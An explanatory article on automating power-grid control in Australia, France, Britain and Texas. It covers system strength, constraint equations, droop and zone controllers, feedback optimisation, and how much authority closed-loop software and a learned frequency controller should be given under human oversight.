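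AEMO has warned every year since 2021 that New South Wales needs more system strength before the Eraring coal station retires. Its 2022 forecast had shortfalls starting around Newcastle and western Sydney in July 2025. In that month Transgrid, the state's transmission company, completed the cost-benefit test it had to pass before buying condensers. Transgrid's circumstances then changed, and in June 2026 the energy regulator decided that Transgrid should hold another short consultation, which the regulator judged would not materially delay the equipment (AER, 2026).

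Condensers can take five years or more to approve, buy and install. According to AEMC's *System security enhancements* (2026), regulators check such projects to protect consumers from unnecessary costs, but the checks may be stopping network companies from completing them in time. AEMC was considering requests from AEMO and two industry groups to change the rules.

The delay could create a lot of work for the control room. If Eraring's units stop before the condensers are running, Transgrid will call on machines it has under contract. If those are unavailable, AEMO may have to intervene up to 30 per cent of the time, according to its *2025 Transition Plan for System Security* (2025). That would be about 2,600 hours in a full year. AEMO also warns that there may sometimes be too few large generators left to order into service.

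Grid-forming batteries might reduce the need for synchronous condensers. In August 2026, AEMO had not yet confirmed that the batteries could meet the minimum requirement for system strength and was starting a trial of their fault current (Heynes, 2026, *Grid-forming BESS not yet confirmed for minimum system strength in Australia*). By late September, it had come to view the batteries more favourably (Twidell, 2026, *A turning point for grid-forming inverters in Australia's grid transition plan*). AEMO would still have to be sure of each battery's settings before it let a coal unit shut down.

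AEMO's 2025 plan describes the security requirements as well understood. *Mysterious voltage oscillations* (Parkinson, 2026) reported that voltage oscillations of unknown cause might delay operation without synchronous generators. Rooftop or other small-scale solar is the main suspected cause. The emergence of a problem this late suggests that the list of requirements may be incomplete.

### Too little demand

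On 4 October 2025, demand on the eastern transmission grid fell to a record low of 9,666 MW, according to PV Tech's *Australia’s NEM sets minimum demand record as rooftop solar reaches 15GW*. Customers were using about 25,000 MW, of which rooftop panels supplied 61 per cent.

Low demand is a security problem because large synchronous generators can't run below a minimum output. Suppose the generators a state needs for system strength have a combined minimum of 2,800 MW. If demand is 2,000 MW and the lines to other states can take 500 MW, the state has 300 MW too much power even with every large wind and solar farm switched off. Batteries could absorb it until they were full. After that, AEMO would have to reduce rooftop solar or switch off some of the generators that keep the grid stable.

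AEMO can turn down large plants through the market, but not most rooftop systems, as AEMO's *2024 minimum demand and emergency backstop* (2024) explains. The states are therefore introducing the emergency backstop. Heynes (2026) reports in *SA Power Networks to test emergency solar shutdown capability across South Australia* that the state scheduled this year's test for 25 August. AEMO is most concerned about Queensland, where it wants more backstop capacity for rare combinations of events, such as a large loss of demand while the state is cut off from its neighbours.

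Synchronous condensers have no minimum output, so replacing half of the generators in the example with them would also eliminate the surplus. AEMO expects to use the backstop rarely if the new equipment arrives on time and more often if it doesn't.

### How constraint equations enforce security limits

Australia's dispatch software already enforces many security limits automatically. Specialists write each limit as a constraint equation, which the software must satisfy when it sets generators' output every five minutes.

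Suppose that if one line trips, a neighbouring line must not carry more than 500 MW. Studies show that 80 per cent of generator A's output and 30 per cent of generator B's would flow through the neighbouring line, and other sources would add 100 MW. The equation is:

0.8 × A + 0.3 × B ≤ 500 − 100

The left side contains the terms the software can change, and the right side is the limit that remains after accounting for everything it can't change. Measurements update the right side for each run, so the limit tightens when other flows grow.

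If A and B each offer 400 MW, the left side is 440, which is 40 too high. The software could cut A by 50 MW or B by 133 MW. A offers power at A$20 per megawatt-hour, B at A$50, and a third plant that doesn't affect the line can replace either at A$80. Cutting A costs 50 × (80 − 20), or A$3,000 an hour, while cutting B costs 133 × (80 − 50), or about A$4,000. The software therefore cuts A, even though A is the cheaper generator.

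Engineers rarely have time to do this calculation for a single line, but the software does it for all the active equations at once. An equation can also protect against unstable voltage or limit a whole state's wind and solar output when few synchronous machines are running. If the software cannot satisfy every equation, penalty prices determine which ones it breaks.

The software's weakness is that it enforces only the limits it has been given. When a line goes out of service, different faults become dangerous, and someone has to make sure the right equations are active. The Operations Technology Roadmap, which AEMO (2022) commissioned to plan its control-room software, describes staff managing many of these limits by hand across two systems, one that monitors the network and one that runs the market. An engineer who sees a problem in the monitoring system has to enter it into the market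 system before dispatch can respond.

A constraint equation cannot start a power station that is switched off. The station's owner normally decides when it runs, so if too few synchronous machines are running, an engineer has to order one to start. Delays in installing synchronous condensers therefore create more manual work while AEMO is trying to reduce it.

### The control-room plan

*Control Room of the Future Research Roadmap* (Kelly, McGuinness and colleagues, 2021), the research that preceded AEMO's plan, describes control rooms whose layout still resembled that of 1980, except that a video wall had replaced the old wall map. The researchers thought that some of the control rooms' tools were inadequate for a grid with so much renewable power.

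AEMO's roadmap sets out what should replace them by about 2030:

| Task | Planned change |
|---|---|
| Security limits | Tools that also look ahead and suggest remedies, then a move towards automatic action |
| Voltage | Forecasts of reactive power needs, then a move towards automatic action |
| Planned outages | Fully automatic studies, with human oversight |
| Records | Automatic logs connected to every tool, with voice entry |
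| Fault investigation | Software that looks for the cause of an event |
| Display | One adjustable view that summarises the grid |

"Towards" automatic action does not specify whether an engineer would still approve each step, so these tools could end up at any of the four levels of authority described earlier. The roadmap estimates that AEMO's control-room technology would cost A$11 million to A$43 million a year, based on spending by five other system operators. The estimate is rough because the companies do not share detailed costs and some of the tools did not yet exist.

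By April 2023 AEMO had turned part of this into projects. AEMO's *Control Room Operations Working Group Overview* (2023) lists a forecasting platform, better grid models, a system for monitoring oscillations and a new tool for assessing reserves. It also lists a management platform that would combine constraints, market notices and orders to generators in one interface, with an "app store" of functions for engineers.

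AEMO seems to be behind schedule on the single view and the automatic records. Monash University researchers who studied its staff found that engineers still worked across many separate applications and handed over shifts informally. The roadmap's 2025 goal for security limits was one set of tools that could check every contingency and look ahead. In 2022 AEMO had separate tools for several kinds of instability on the eastern grid and none for frequency.

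### Taking over from the software

Under the roadmap, engineers would work further ahead of real time but also provide manual backup at all times, and these two roles conflict. Suppose the voltage software fails at one in the afternoon while an engineer is studying the evening, when solar output will fade. To take over, the engineer must find out what the voltage is doing, what the software has just changed and which procedure applies. One participant in the Monash study, who was already following events, needed two and a half minutes to investigate a single line trip. In Spain, the final voltage rise caused its first large trip in less than a minute.

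How much this matters depends on the type of failure. As in Texas, dispatch software that stops on a calm day does little harm at first, but wrong results can go unnoticed, especially if the engineer is preparing for the evening. If an unusual disturbance both endangers the grid and makes the software malfunction, the engineer has to deal with both problems at once.

AEMO's main answer is training. The roadmap calls for a copy of every tool in a simulator or "operations readiness centre", where engineers can practise handling failures that rarely happen on the real grid. The single view should also show them the state of the grid more quickly. Studying the afternoon's likely weak points in advance also prepares engineers to recognise some problems when they occur, but only as far as the forecast is accurate. *Enhanced tools necessary for managing a high distributed solar photovoltaic electricity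 system*, by AEMO staff Panicciari, Curtis and Grantham, reports that rooftop solar is making changes in demand steeper and that AEMO needs better tools to manage them.

The doubts come mostly from research on automation in general, not from critics of AEMO's plan. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens warned in 2000 that people who leave decisions to a machine can lose track of the situation, trust the machine too much and forget how to do the work. Simulator training works well against forgotten skills but much less well against losing track, because a well-practised engineer may still not know what the live grid did in the past five minutes.

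Manual backup is therefore realistic for slow tasks such as planning outages or activating the constraints for a line that is already out. Fast voltage control is too quick for manual backup, so it needs another automatic device or a safe setting that the equipment falls back to. Five-minute dispatch is hard to take over manually because it involves so many plants.

AEMO could also keep one engineer on the live grid while the others work ahead. That engineer would be ready to take over, but would spend most shifts watching software that needed no intervention, and people are not good at staying alert while doing that.

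## Central coordination or local device control

Control that is too fast for engineers to carry out can run in several places. A computer in the control centre receives measurements from the whole grid, but it needs communication links, a model of the network and time to calculate. A device at a battery or wind farm can react within milliseconds, but it measures only the voltage and current at its own terminals, so it can't detect an overloaded line 50 km away. Zone controllers are a compromise between the two, and each manages a small part of the network.

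### Where the delay comes from

| Step or type of control | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Protection device in a substation | Milliseconds |
| Interval between readings at an inverter plant | 60 to 1,000 milliseconds |
| Sending a command within the plant | 9 to 750 milliseconds |
| Calculating new set-points for 42 wind farms | Under 40 milliseconds |
| Automatic generation control | A signal every few seconds, taking effect over minutes |
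| Curtailment order to a French wind farm | About 1 minute |
| Economic dispatch | Every 5 to 15 minutes |

Dall'Anese and colleagues give the times for inverter plants, generation control and dispatch. Ortmann, Maeght and colleagues timed the calculation on an ordinary notebook computer in *Online Feedback Optimization for Subtransmission Grid Control* (2022). *Robust MPC for temperature management on electrical transmission lines* (2018) assumes the minute for a curtailment order. The figures come from different settings, but they suggest that collecting readings and delivering orders takes longer than calculating.

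Even control within a single plant can be slow. A large solar or battery plant has a controller that measures total output at the grid connection and divides commands among many inverters. At the slowest, the plant could take 1.75 seconds to react to a change. If grid frequency were falling at 0.44 hertz per second, as in the British example at the lowest planned inertia, it would drop 0.77 hertz in that time, compared with 0.03 hertz if the plant reacted at its fastest.

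Delay can also make control unstable, as when batteries act on old frequency readings. If a plant's controller takes its next reading before its last command has taken effect, it orders the same change twice. Smaller corrections avoid the instability but take longer to reach the target.

### Local control with fixed settings

The simplest local rule is droop:

P = P₀ + K × (50 − f)

A plant can set its own output from the frequency it measures, using the rule P = P₀ + K(50 − f), where P is the plant's output, P₀ is its scheduled output, f is the frequency and K is a setting in megawatts per hertz. With K at 200, a plant adds 20 MW when frequency falls to 49.9 hertz. British batteries follow a more complex curve based on the same principle.

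Grid-following inverters use the rule in this form. A grid-forming inverter reverses it, measuring its own power and adjusting the frequency of its voltage wave:

f = 50 − (P − P₀) ÷ K

Suppose two grid-forming batteries supply a small grid, one with its setting K at 200 and the other at 100. If demand rises by 30 MW, both settle at 49.9 hertz, with the first supplying 20 MW more and the second 10 MW more. They share the load in proportion to their settings without exchanging messages, so they can keep doing this if communications fail.

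But droop doesn't depend on prices or line limits, so the first battery adds its 20 MW even if the line beside it is already at its limit. Someone also has to choose K in advance for every condition that may occur on the grid. Dall'Anese and colleagues add that controllers that are each stable alone can be unstable when connected.

### When many plants share a bad setting

In May 2021 a fault near Odessa in west Texas caused solar and wind plants up to 200 miles away to reduce output. TRC's *NERC Issues Odessa Texas Disturbance Report* summarises the investigation by NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid. The largest cause of lost solar output was that inverters at two plants, together producing 389 MW, could no longer track the grid's voltage wave. Investigators linked this problem to one manufacturer.

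A nearly identical event followed at the same location on 4 June 2022. The grid's protection cleared the original fault normally, according to NERC's *June 2022 Odessa Disturbance*, but solar plants and synchronous generators disconnected or cut their output. Developments Today's *New standards follow years of investigation* puts the loss at 2,555 MW, close to the 2,750 MW loss that Texas plans for its grid to withstand.

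ERCOT (2022) attributed 1,115 MW of the loss to inverters from a single manufacturer. Some tripped because of the kind of protection that disconnected small British generators on 9 August 2019. It is meant to stop an inverter in an isolated section of a local network from endangering people repairing the line. These inverters tripped when the voltage wave shifted by more than 15 degrees (about 0.7 milliseconds at 60 hertz), which a distant fault can cause. Inverters on the high-voltage grid were not required to have this protection and did not need it for their own safety. The manufacturer recommended raising the threshold to 35 degrees or switching the protection off.

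Other fixes included raising overvoltage limits closer to what the equipment could withstand and making frequency protection wait longer before tripping, according to TRC's *Insights from the Odessa II Power System Disturbance*.

Settings shared across plants make large simultaneous losses more likely. Suppose ten plants of 200 MW each have a 1 per cent chance of tripping on a given fault. If they trip independently, three or more trip together in about one fault in 9,000. If a shared setting trips all ten on the same faults, one fault in a hundred removes 2,000 MW. The average loss is 20 MW per fault in both cases, so a record of each plant's average performance would not reveal the danger.

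Ric O'Connell of the research group GridLab told E&E News that Odessa caused a stir because many people had blamed earlier solar trips in California on old equipment (*Why solar ‘tripping’ is a grid threat for renewables*).

### France's zone automata

France's system operator, RTE, uses zone controllers called NAZA (new adaptive zone automata) on its 63 and 90 kV lines, which connect the long-distance grid to local networks. *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* (Parisot, 2025) shows them as the middle of three layers.

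| Layer | Area | Speed | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | One substation | Milliseconds | Protect people and equipment as a last resort |
| Zone automaton | About ten substations | Seconds | Correct flows, following set-points from the control centre |
| Control centre | Whole grid | Minutes to days | Forecast, choose set-points and coordinate the zones |

The automaton uses model predictive control. At each step it predicts the coming flows, finds the cheapest series of actions that keeps them within limits, and carries out only the first. It then takes new measurements and repeats the calculation. *Zonal congestion management mixing large battery storage systems and generation curtailment* (Straub, Olaru and colleagues, 2018) develops such a controller and simulates it on RTE's data.

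The prediction matters because some actions are slower than others. Suppose a line with a 70 MW limit suddenly carries 82 MW. A battery on the sending side can absorb the extra 12 MW at once, while an order to curtail the wind farms takes a minute to take effect. The controller can use the battery for that minute and then stop it, without ordering the same curtailment twice.

Such overloads can be rare. In a simulated year for one 90 kV zone in western France, *Congestion management within a multi-service scheduling coordination scheme* found that the flow across the zone averaged 35 MW and peaked at 83 MW. Two of the zone's lines had a permanent summer limit of 70 MW. RTE therefore accepts some curtailment and pays the owners for it, instead of building lines needed for only a few hours a year.

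RTE's *Schéma décennal de développement du réseau* (2025) repeats an estimate from RTE's previous plan that this policy avoids €7 billion of investment over 15 years. Most of that saving is still a forecast, because it depends on automata that RTE has only begun to install. RTE had three in service at the end of 2022 and 15 at the end of 2024, according to *Développement d'un réseau électrique intelligent* (2025), a report by the French energy regulator, CRE. CRE set targets for another 50 by the end of 2028, and RTE aims to cover all its 63 and 90 kV lines by 2040.

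According to CRE, RTE estimates that the policy created room for 18 GW of new generation between 2021 and 2024 and avoided about €1.8 billion of investment, while curtailment cost about €15 million a year. That cost may rise as owners use more of the new capacity.

A zone controller may also have too few controllable plants to relieve the lines, as already happens in some places. Low-voltage solar connected to Enedis, France's main distribution company, grew from 5.5 GW in 2021 to 11.5 GW in 2024, and most of it has no equipment for remote curtailment. Enedis has its own curtailment scheme, Reflex, and CRE required the two companies to make their systems compatible by January 2026.

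### Correcting set-points from measurements

A conventional central optimiser calculates every line flow from a full network model and estimates of all demand and generation. Online feedback optimisation measures the flows instead, makes a small correction and measures again. In the version by Ortmann and colleagues, the update is:

u(k+1) = u(k) + w

For a single control, the correction w comes from this problem:

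minimise: g × w + ½ × G × w²

subject to:

- u(k) + w within the equipment's limits
- y + S × w within the grid's limits

The terms are:

- **u**: the present set-point, such as a wind farm's output
- **k**: the number of the step, with one step every second in this case
- **w**: the change to make now
- **g**: how much the cost, here mainly curtailed energy and network losses, rises for each unit added to u
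- **G**: a penalty on large changes, which the designer chooses
- **y**: the latest measurement, such as the flow on a line
- **S**: the sensitivity, or how much y changes for each unit added to u

Only S has to come from a network model, and it can be approximate. Suppose a line with a 100 MW limit carries 110 MW, and the controller assumes that each megawatt cut from a wind farm takes 0.5 MW off the line. It therefore cuts 20 MW. If each megawatt cut actually takes 0.4 MW off the line, the flow falls to 102 MW. The controller then measures the remaining 2 MW excess and cuts another 4 MW, which lowers the flow to 100.4 MW. An optimiser that solved its model once with the same estimate would have left the line at 102 MW.

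However, if the true effect were more than twice the assumed one, a controller that tried to close the whole gap at every step would overshoot further each time. A larger G reduces that risk by making the steps smaller.

Ortmann and colleagues, some of whom work for RTE, simulated the method on a model of the real French grid. In the simulation, they controlled ten transformers and 42 wind farms with a total capacity of 1,274 MW, in an area of northern France where wind power exceeds what the lines can carry. In the summer of 2021, wind farms there had to stay below a fixed limit. At full wind, feedback optimisation let the simulated farms deliver about 90 per cent of the available power, against 60 per cent under the fixed limit chosen for comparison. Perfect knowledge of the sensitivities and costs raised the figure only to 91 per cent.

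The simulation assumed that wind farms reported their available power and followed new set-points within each one-second cycle. It calculated only the settled state after each change, so it could not show whether the controls would interact badly during the transition. Some lines briefly exceeded their limits in the simulation.

How neighbouring controllers would affect each other was still an open question. *Tutorial on Congestion Control in Multi-Area Transmission Grids* (2023) extends the method to several areas. *Influence of Controller Tuning on Cascaded Flexibility Provision with Feedback Optimization* (2026) studies a hierarchy of controllers for different voltage levels, in which a lower-level controller adjusts the power it exchanges with the level above while staying within its own limits.

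### Keeping the layers or merging them

Dall'Anese and colleagues describe two research directions, which different grids could combine. One keeps the existing layers and adds inverters to them, for example by letting solar plants and batteries follow automatic generation control. A solar plant without storage would have to run below its available output so that it could produce more on request. The other moves tasks between layers, so that work now done every few minutes happens within seconds.

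Their four examples range from a small change to a much larger one.

| Example | Change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Generation control that respects line limits | Replaces fixed shares between plants with feedback optimisation, leaving dispatch unchanged | Equations, with conditions for stability left open |
| Generation control merged with dispatch | Continuously updates plants' output and trade between areas | One-hour simulation |
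| Fast correction of frequency | Estimates a sudden change in demand and orders inverters to match it within seconds | Simulation of one disturbance |
| Coordination of virtual power plants | The system operator requests a total from each group of small units, and the group divides it | Equations and a proposed design |

In the second example, the merged controller ran a test grid with 15 generating units and three data centres. The conventional arrangement dispatched the grid every 15 minutes. Merging the layers reduced typical frequency deviations from 144 to 93 thousandths of a hertz and cut the hour's cost above the theoretical optimum from $289 to $90. Much of the gain came from replacing dispatch targets that were up to 15 minutes old, so it would probably be smaller on grids such as Texas's that already dispatch every five minutes.

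The cheapest setting also ran lines at their limits, so any error caused an overload. With a 10 per cent safety margin, overloads fell to 4.2 MWh, compared with 9.4 MWh under conventional control. The extra cost rose to $171, which was still less than under conventional control.

The third example restores frequency quickly, but it needs an accurate model of the grid and assumes that demand changes once and then stays constant. Its equations leave out communication delay, which could matter for a controller meant to act within seconds.

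The article covers frequency and active power but not the design of voltage control and protection, so its examples do not address the problems behind the trips in Spain or at Odessa. Dall'Anese and colleagues also stress that nobody can switch off the grid to rebuild it, so any new design has to work alongside the old one at every stage.

### How central control fails

Feedback corrects errors in the model but relies on timely measurements. In the earlier example, suppose the order to cut 20 MW takes a minute to reach the wind farm. The line still carries 110 MW a second later, so the controller orders another 20 MW cut, and after ten seconds it has ordered a 200 MW wind farm to stop. The controller needs to make smaller cuts or account for orders that have not yet taken effect.

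A meter stuck at 110 MW would have the same result. A meter stuck at 90 MW would be more dangerous for the grid, because the controller would keep raising output while the line overloaded. This would continue until protection disconnected the line. Comparing the reading with others nearby can catch such a fault, but that requires more instruments and some of the modelling that feedback was meant to avoid.

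A central controller is also a single point of failure. A backup computer protects against a broken machine, but not against an error in software that both computers run or the loss of the links to the plants. RTE has identified 650 substations as essential for real-time control, and in early 2025, 132 of them still lacked a communication link operated by RTE. RTE also has to deal with the closure by 2030 of old copper telephone lines serving 3,400 sites.

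Local control limits the damage from such failures. If the control centre stops sending orders, droop control still responds to frequency and protection still disconnects overloaded equipment, though nobody is coordinating the flows. For that reason, the French arrangement lets the control centre improve the plan without making the fastest protection depend on it.

### The decisions that move to people

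With local control, people make decisions in the months before a fault, when they choose and test settings, rather than during the fault. At Odessa, no engineer decided that the solar plants should trip. The plants had isolation protection because an American product standard required it for certification. ERCOT held follow-up calls with the manufacturer and three owners in the week of 22 August 2022, eleven weeks after the second event, and the owners then had to request the change.

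Central and zonal control need similar decisions. In the French simulation, a low penalty on transformer adjustments led the controller to adjust the transformers so often that they might wear out quickly. With a penalty ten times higher, it adjusted them only when the grid reached its limit. Someone also has to decide how close to their limits the lines should run, which is what the safety margin in the merged controller sets.

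Testing is difficult because, as with battery response curves, a wrong setting can go unnoticed until a serious fault. Dall'Anese and colleagues recommend designing controls with a simple model before checking them in detailed simulations. They do not specify how much an operator must retest after a change to a device, its settings or its software.

Maintenance teams must also be able to apply the right setting once it is found. According to pv magazine (2022), investigators of the 2021 solar losses in California found that some teams could not change their inverters' settings because they did not have the passwords.

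## How much authority to give closed-loop automation

Letting software act without approval is not always justified when engineers are too slow for an event or too few for the number of units. The task may already be automatic, a better display may save enough time, or one engineer may be able to approve a hundred actions together.

### The argument from speed

In *Generative Autonomous Grid Control*, Shamseldein (2026) argues that grids need more automation because declining inertia is shrinking the time for corrective action "beyond the cognitive limits of human operators". Shamseldein proposes a controller based on a decision transformer, a neural network of the same family as those behind chatbots. It predicts the next control action instead of the next word.

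The controller takes over secondary frequency control, which brings frequency back to target after governors have stopped its fall. Every tenth of a second it reads about 700 values and sets the output of 48 generators. Shamseldein trained it on 12 simulated hours of a conventional automatic controller, with random errors added to vary the results, so it never has to experiment on a live grid. In use, the new controller receives a performance target better than the results in those records and is meant to combine the best parts of them.

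Two checks screen each proposal:

1. The first estimates the new flow on each of 233 lines and rejects a proposal that would overload one.
2. The second treats the whole grid as a single rotating machine and simulates the next second. It rejects a proposal if frequency would fall to 59.4 hertz, where customers start to lose power, or change faster than 0.5 hertz per second.

After a rejection, the conventional controller acts instead. The whole cycle takes about 10 milliseconds.

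Shamseldein tested the design on a simplified model of the north-eastern North American grid, with wind turbines in place of the 14 largest generators. Over 22 runs of 40 seconds, the design reduced the accumulated area control error, a measure of how far a region is from its target balance, by more than 99 per cent. But the conventional controller's error averaged only 0.26 megawatt-seconds, less than a tenth of a kilowatt-hour, so there was almost no error to remove. The lowest frequency was 59.407 hertz with either controller. Generation cost about 2 per cent more with the new one, a difference well within the variation between runs.

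The simulation also rebalanced supply and demand at every step, which kept frequency close to normal whichever controller was running. Some of the reported figures are hard to reconcile. At the stated maximum rate of change of 0.01 hertz per second, frequency would take 59 seconds to fall from 60 to 59.407 hertz, which is longer than a run lasted.

The most informative result came from changing the inertia, which on a real grid varies from hour to hour. The checks rejected 1.6 per cent of proposals at the level of inertia used for the main test, but 99.9 per cent at the grid's original, higher level, leaving the conventional controller to act in nearly every case. The training data had covered that higher level too.

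Of 20 simulated line trips, 19 gave no result because the power-flow calculation did not solve, a failure Shamseldein attributes to the solver. None of the tests used late or corrupted measurements. The second check represents the grid as one machine, so it can't detect regions swinging against each other, as they did on the morning of the Iberian blackout.

Shamseldein writes that deep reinforcement learning, a related method that learns by trial and error, is "virtually non-existent" in real control rooms because experimenting on a live grid is too dangerous and system operators can't get physics-based assurance from an opaque network. Training on records avoids the need to experiment on a live grid, but the checks provide assurance only against the dangers they simulate.

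### What speed justifies

Secondary frequency control is already automatic, so this design would replace one automatic controller with another and take no decision away from an engineer. In the British power cut of 2019, which Shamseldein cites as evidence that automatic response is urgent, the response was already automatic, but the grid had too little of it. The paper's scale of grid autonomy also lists five-minute dispatch as a task in which a person approves the set-points, although in Texas software sends them without approval.

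Faster disturbances justify improving the devices that act in the first second after a fault and that people never controlled by hand. They also justify automating some tasks that engineers now have between ten seconds and a few minutes to do, such as switching reactors in Spain, relieving a line after a fault or calling on reserve when frequency is low. Each of these tasks needs a controller with a short list of permitted actions.

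Separate devices may work against each other, as British curtailment schemes did when they cancelled NESO's instructions, and that is a good reason to coordinate them. A control centre can do so by sending each device its targets and limits in advance, as RTE does with its zone controllers in France. This coordination doesn't require one program with authority over the whole grid during a fault.

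### When approval becomes a formality

The volume argument is stronger, because it applies even when operators have time to think. NESO's 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026 averaged about 4.6 a minute. Spending 30 seconds on each would take 1,667 hours a month, or more than two people working around the clock. Spending two minutes on each would take more than nine people.

NESO could hire people to check the software's proposed actions, but they might not catch many errors. If the software were wrong once in 1,000 actions, someone checking an action every 30 seconds would see about one error every eight hours. People in that position tend to start approving by habit, and their approvals would then be recorded as human decisions even though nobody had really assessed the proposals.

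There are other ways to keep people in charge:

| What the engineer does | What the engineer can catch | What the engineer may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | A strange instruction to one unit | A rare error among many correct actions |
| Approves a batch | A wrong total or an unusual cost | A few wrong units within a correct total |
| Approves limits and objectives | An unsafe plan before it starts | A poor action within the limits |
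| Audits afterwards | Repeated errors and gradual decline | The first error, until the harm is done |

Britain's bulk dispatch already works in batches. Suppose the software proposes 5 MW from each of 100 batteries. The engineer sees 500 MW at a normal price and approves it in seconds. If 20 of those batteries are behind a line with room for only 50 MW, they would send 100 MW down it, but the total would still look right. A useful approval screen would therefore show what is unusual about a batch, such as a line close to its limit.

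An engineer sets limits on the software before it acts. Suppose the software runs every five minutes and an engineer needs ten minutes to notice a fault and stop it. The software could send three sets of bad instructions in that time, at zero, five and ten minutes. If the grid can spare 900 MW of reserve to cover such an error, each run should be able to move at most 300 MW. A separate program should enforce this cap, so that the fault behind the bad instructions can't also remove it.

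An audit can be small. If one action in 1,000 was wrong, a random sample of 3,000 of June's 200,000 actions would have a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one error. NESO's skip rates and its performance checks on batteries are also audits, but they cover all the data. Audits suit actions that are easy to undo. For routine dispatch, a system operator could combine limits with audits and ask an engineer to approve only actions outside the limits.

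### An engineer who adjusts the controller

In *Human-on-the-loop Resilient Control of Inverter-Based Resources Under Actuator Degradation*, Dehghani, Khan and Nazaripouya (2026) give the engineer a role of this kind in controlling an inverter that has lost part of its capacity through a fault or a cyberattack. The engineer estimates the remaining capacity and chooses a number, μ, that sets how much of it to hold back for the next disturbance. The controller then makes the fast adjustments alone.

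When ideal voltage control would need an output u above a soft limit L, the controller delivers:

output = (u + μ × L) ÷ (1 + μ)

In the simulation, the inverter's physical limit was 0.7 units and the soft limit about 0.6. If ideal control needed 0.8 units, a μ of 1.2 would give an output of 0.69, almost at the physical limit. A μ of 10 would give 0.62, which keeps more in reserve but lets the voltage drift further from its target.

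Dehghani and colleagues simulated one inverter that lost half its capacity, lost further capacity 50 seconds later, and faced higher demand 50 seconds after that. Raising the parameter μ from 1.2 to 10 at the second loss kept the voltage within limits, but under a conventional fault-tolerant controller it fell below 90 per cent of normal.

No real engineer took part. The simulation supplied suitable settings as soon as each fault occurred, but a real engineer would have to investigate first. The two controllers also had different designs, so the comparison can't isolate what human judgement added.

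The controller could be dangerous because the less weight it gives an engineer's report of damage, the more capacity it assumes the inverter has left. It averages the engineer's estimate with full capacity, using a weight for the estimate that depends on past performance. If an engineer correctly reports that half the capacity is left but the estimate has a weight of 0.5, the controller assumes three-quarters. Doubt about the engineer should make the controller more cautious.

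The general idea is still useful, because one judgement can govern thousands of fast actions. It would be more practical for engineers to choose the settings for likely faults beforehand.

### The case for more authority

The best reason to remove an approval requirement is that nothing happens when the engineer who must approve is busy. Spain's disconnected reactors are the clearest example. This argument applies where doing nothing is more dangerous than acting wrongly, but it is weak for deciding six hours ahead to start a power station.

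Software is also more consistent than engineers. Two engineers may choose different units in the same conditions, so owners can't predict whose unit will lose income. A program produces the same result each time. It repeats any error until its designers correct it, but one correction then applies to every shift. A system operator can get much of this consistency by giving every engineer the same recommendation.

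Saving money is a fairly weak argument for closed-loop automation, at least in Britain. NESO estimates that skips, where cheaper units are passed over for more expensive ones, account for only about 1 per cent of its balancing costs, and batch approval could recover part of that while still requiring an engineer's approval. Savings may be larger in congested parts of the network, which the estimate leaves out, but nobody has yet shown how much would come from removing the engineer's approval and how much from better calculation.

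### The case for restraint

Software can fail in conditions its designers didn't prepare for. NESO's demand forecasts became much worse in the heatwave of June 2026, and Shamseldein's network produced almost no acceptable proposals at a different level of inertia. Engineers also have little experience of unprecedented conditions and may be slower to find an answer, but they can recognise that a situation is strange and act cautiously. Designers can make software do something similar by having it hand over to engineers when its inputs leave the tested range, but only if they have defined that range well.

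A single fault can also repeat across many units, as when a shared setting disconnected solar plants across west Texas. An engineer who misreads a screen, by contrast, usually sends one bad instruction. System operators can reduce the risk of repeated faults by introducing new software in stages, using more than one supplier and capping the total power that any one program can move. They need to know which plants share the same software to do this.

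Cyberattack is a serious objection to closed-loop automation, but keeping people in charge is only a partial defence. In December 2015, attackers took over control-room computers at Ukrainian distribution companies and opened circuit breakers remotely, cutting off about 225,000 customers. People ran those control rooms, and the attackers used the same controls they did. Staff restored power within hours by manually switching equipment at the substations. An attacker who can falsify an engineer's screen can also get the engineer to approve a harmful action. Limits inside each device, which no remote command can change, protect against false instructions from either an engineer's account or an optimiser.

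Responsibility becomes less clear when software acts. If a bad instruction causes a power cut, the fault may lie in the supplier's code, a limit that a manager approved or a measurement from a plant owner. Having an engineer approve every action would not solve this, because at 4.6 actions a minute the engineer would take the blame without having any real control. A fairer arrangement would name in advance who is responsible for the limits, the testing and the decision to switch the software off.

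The hardest objection to answer is that when the software fails, engineers have to take over without knowing what it was just doing. Training can't give them that knowledge, so the software has to keep a short, readable record of its recent actions.

### What Nordic control-room staff say

Some operators who would have to manage that handover want more automation. In *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools in power grid operations*, Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators. The operators reported more active balancing work and saw automation as essential, but worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need. Experience with outdated systems and too many tools had made them hesitant.

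Svensson's earlier thesis, *Being in Control* (2025), seems to report the same survey in more detail. Sixty per cent of respondents were optimistic about more automated tools, and 80 per cent expected such tools to make their work more efficient. Yet 60 per cent were dissatisfied with their current tools. One balancing engineer said everything had to be automated, because people could not repeat the existing manual work every 15 minutes. Another asked whether they would "keep the manual fallback procedures fresh" or forget how to do the work without automation. A third expected to spend more time fixing bugs and doubted that colleagues wanted to learn that skill.

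With so few respondents, each person accounts for about seven percentage points. The survey also measured attitudes, so it can't show how well engineers would supervise the software. But the answers are similar to those from AEMO's workshop. In both, staff wanted help with the volume of work and had reasons to distrust the tools they were getting. Making the tools more reliable might do more for acceptance than promising that an engineer will always approve the result.

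### Rules, optimisers and learned models

The evidence needed to trust this software depends on how it works, though people often call all of it "AI". A fixed rule, such as a battery's response curve, is the easiest to trust, because testers can check the whole curve. The remaining risks are a badly chosen setting and unexpected interactions with other devices.

An optimiser's answer is hard to predict because it depends on thousands of prices and measurements. Checking the answer is easier than finding it, because a second program can confirm, without repeating the search for the cheapest solution, that supply matches demand and no line exceeds its limit. Neither program will detect a missing limit or an error in a measurement they both use.

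Designers can't read a learned model's control rule from its program, so they have to infer its behaviour from tests, and good results in one range of conditions may not carry over to another. Shamseldein proposes putting an independent check between the model and the grid. This makes a learned model safer, but the assurance then comes from the check and the conventional controller behind it. If the check cannot detect a type of danger, the model's good average performance does not make up for that gap.

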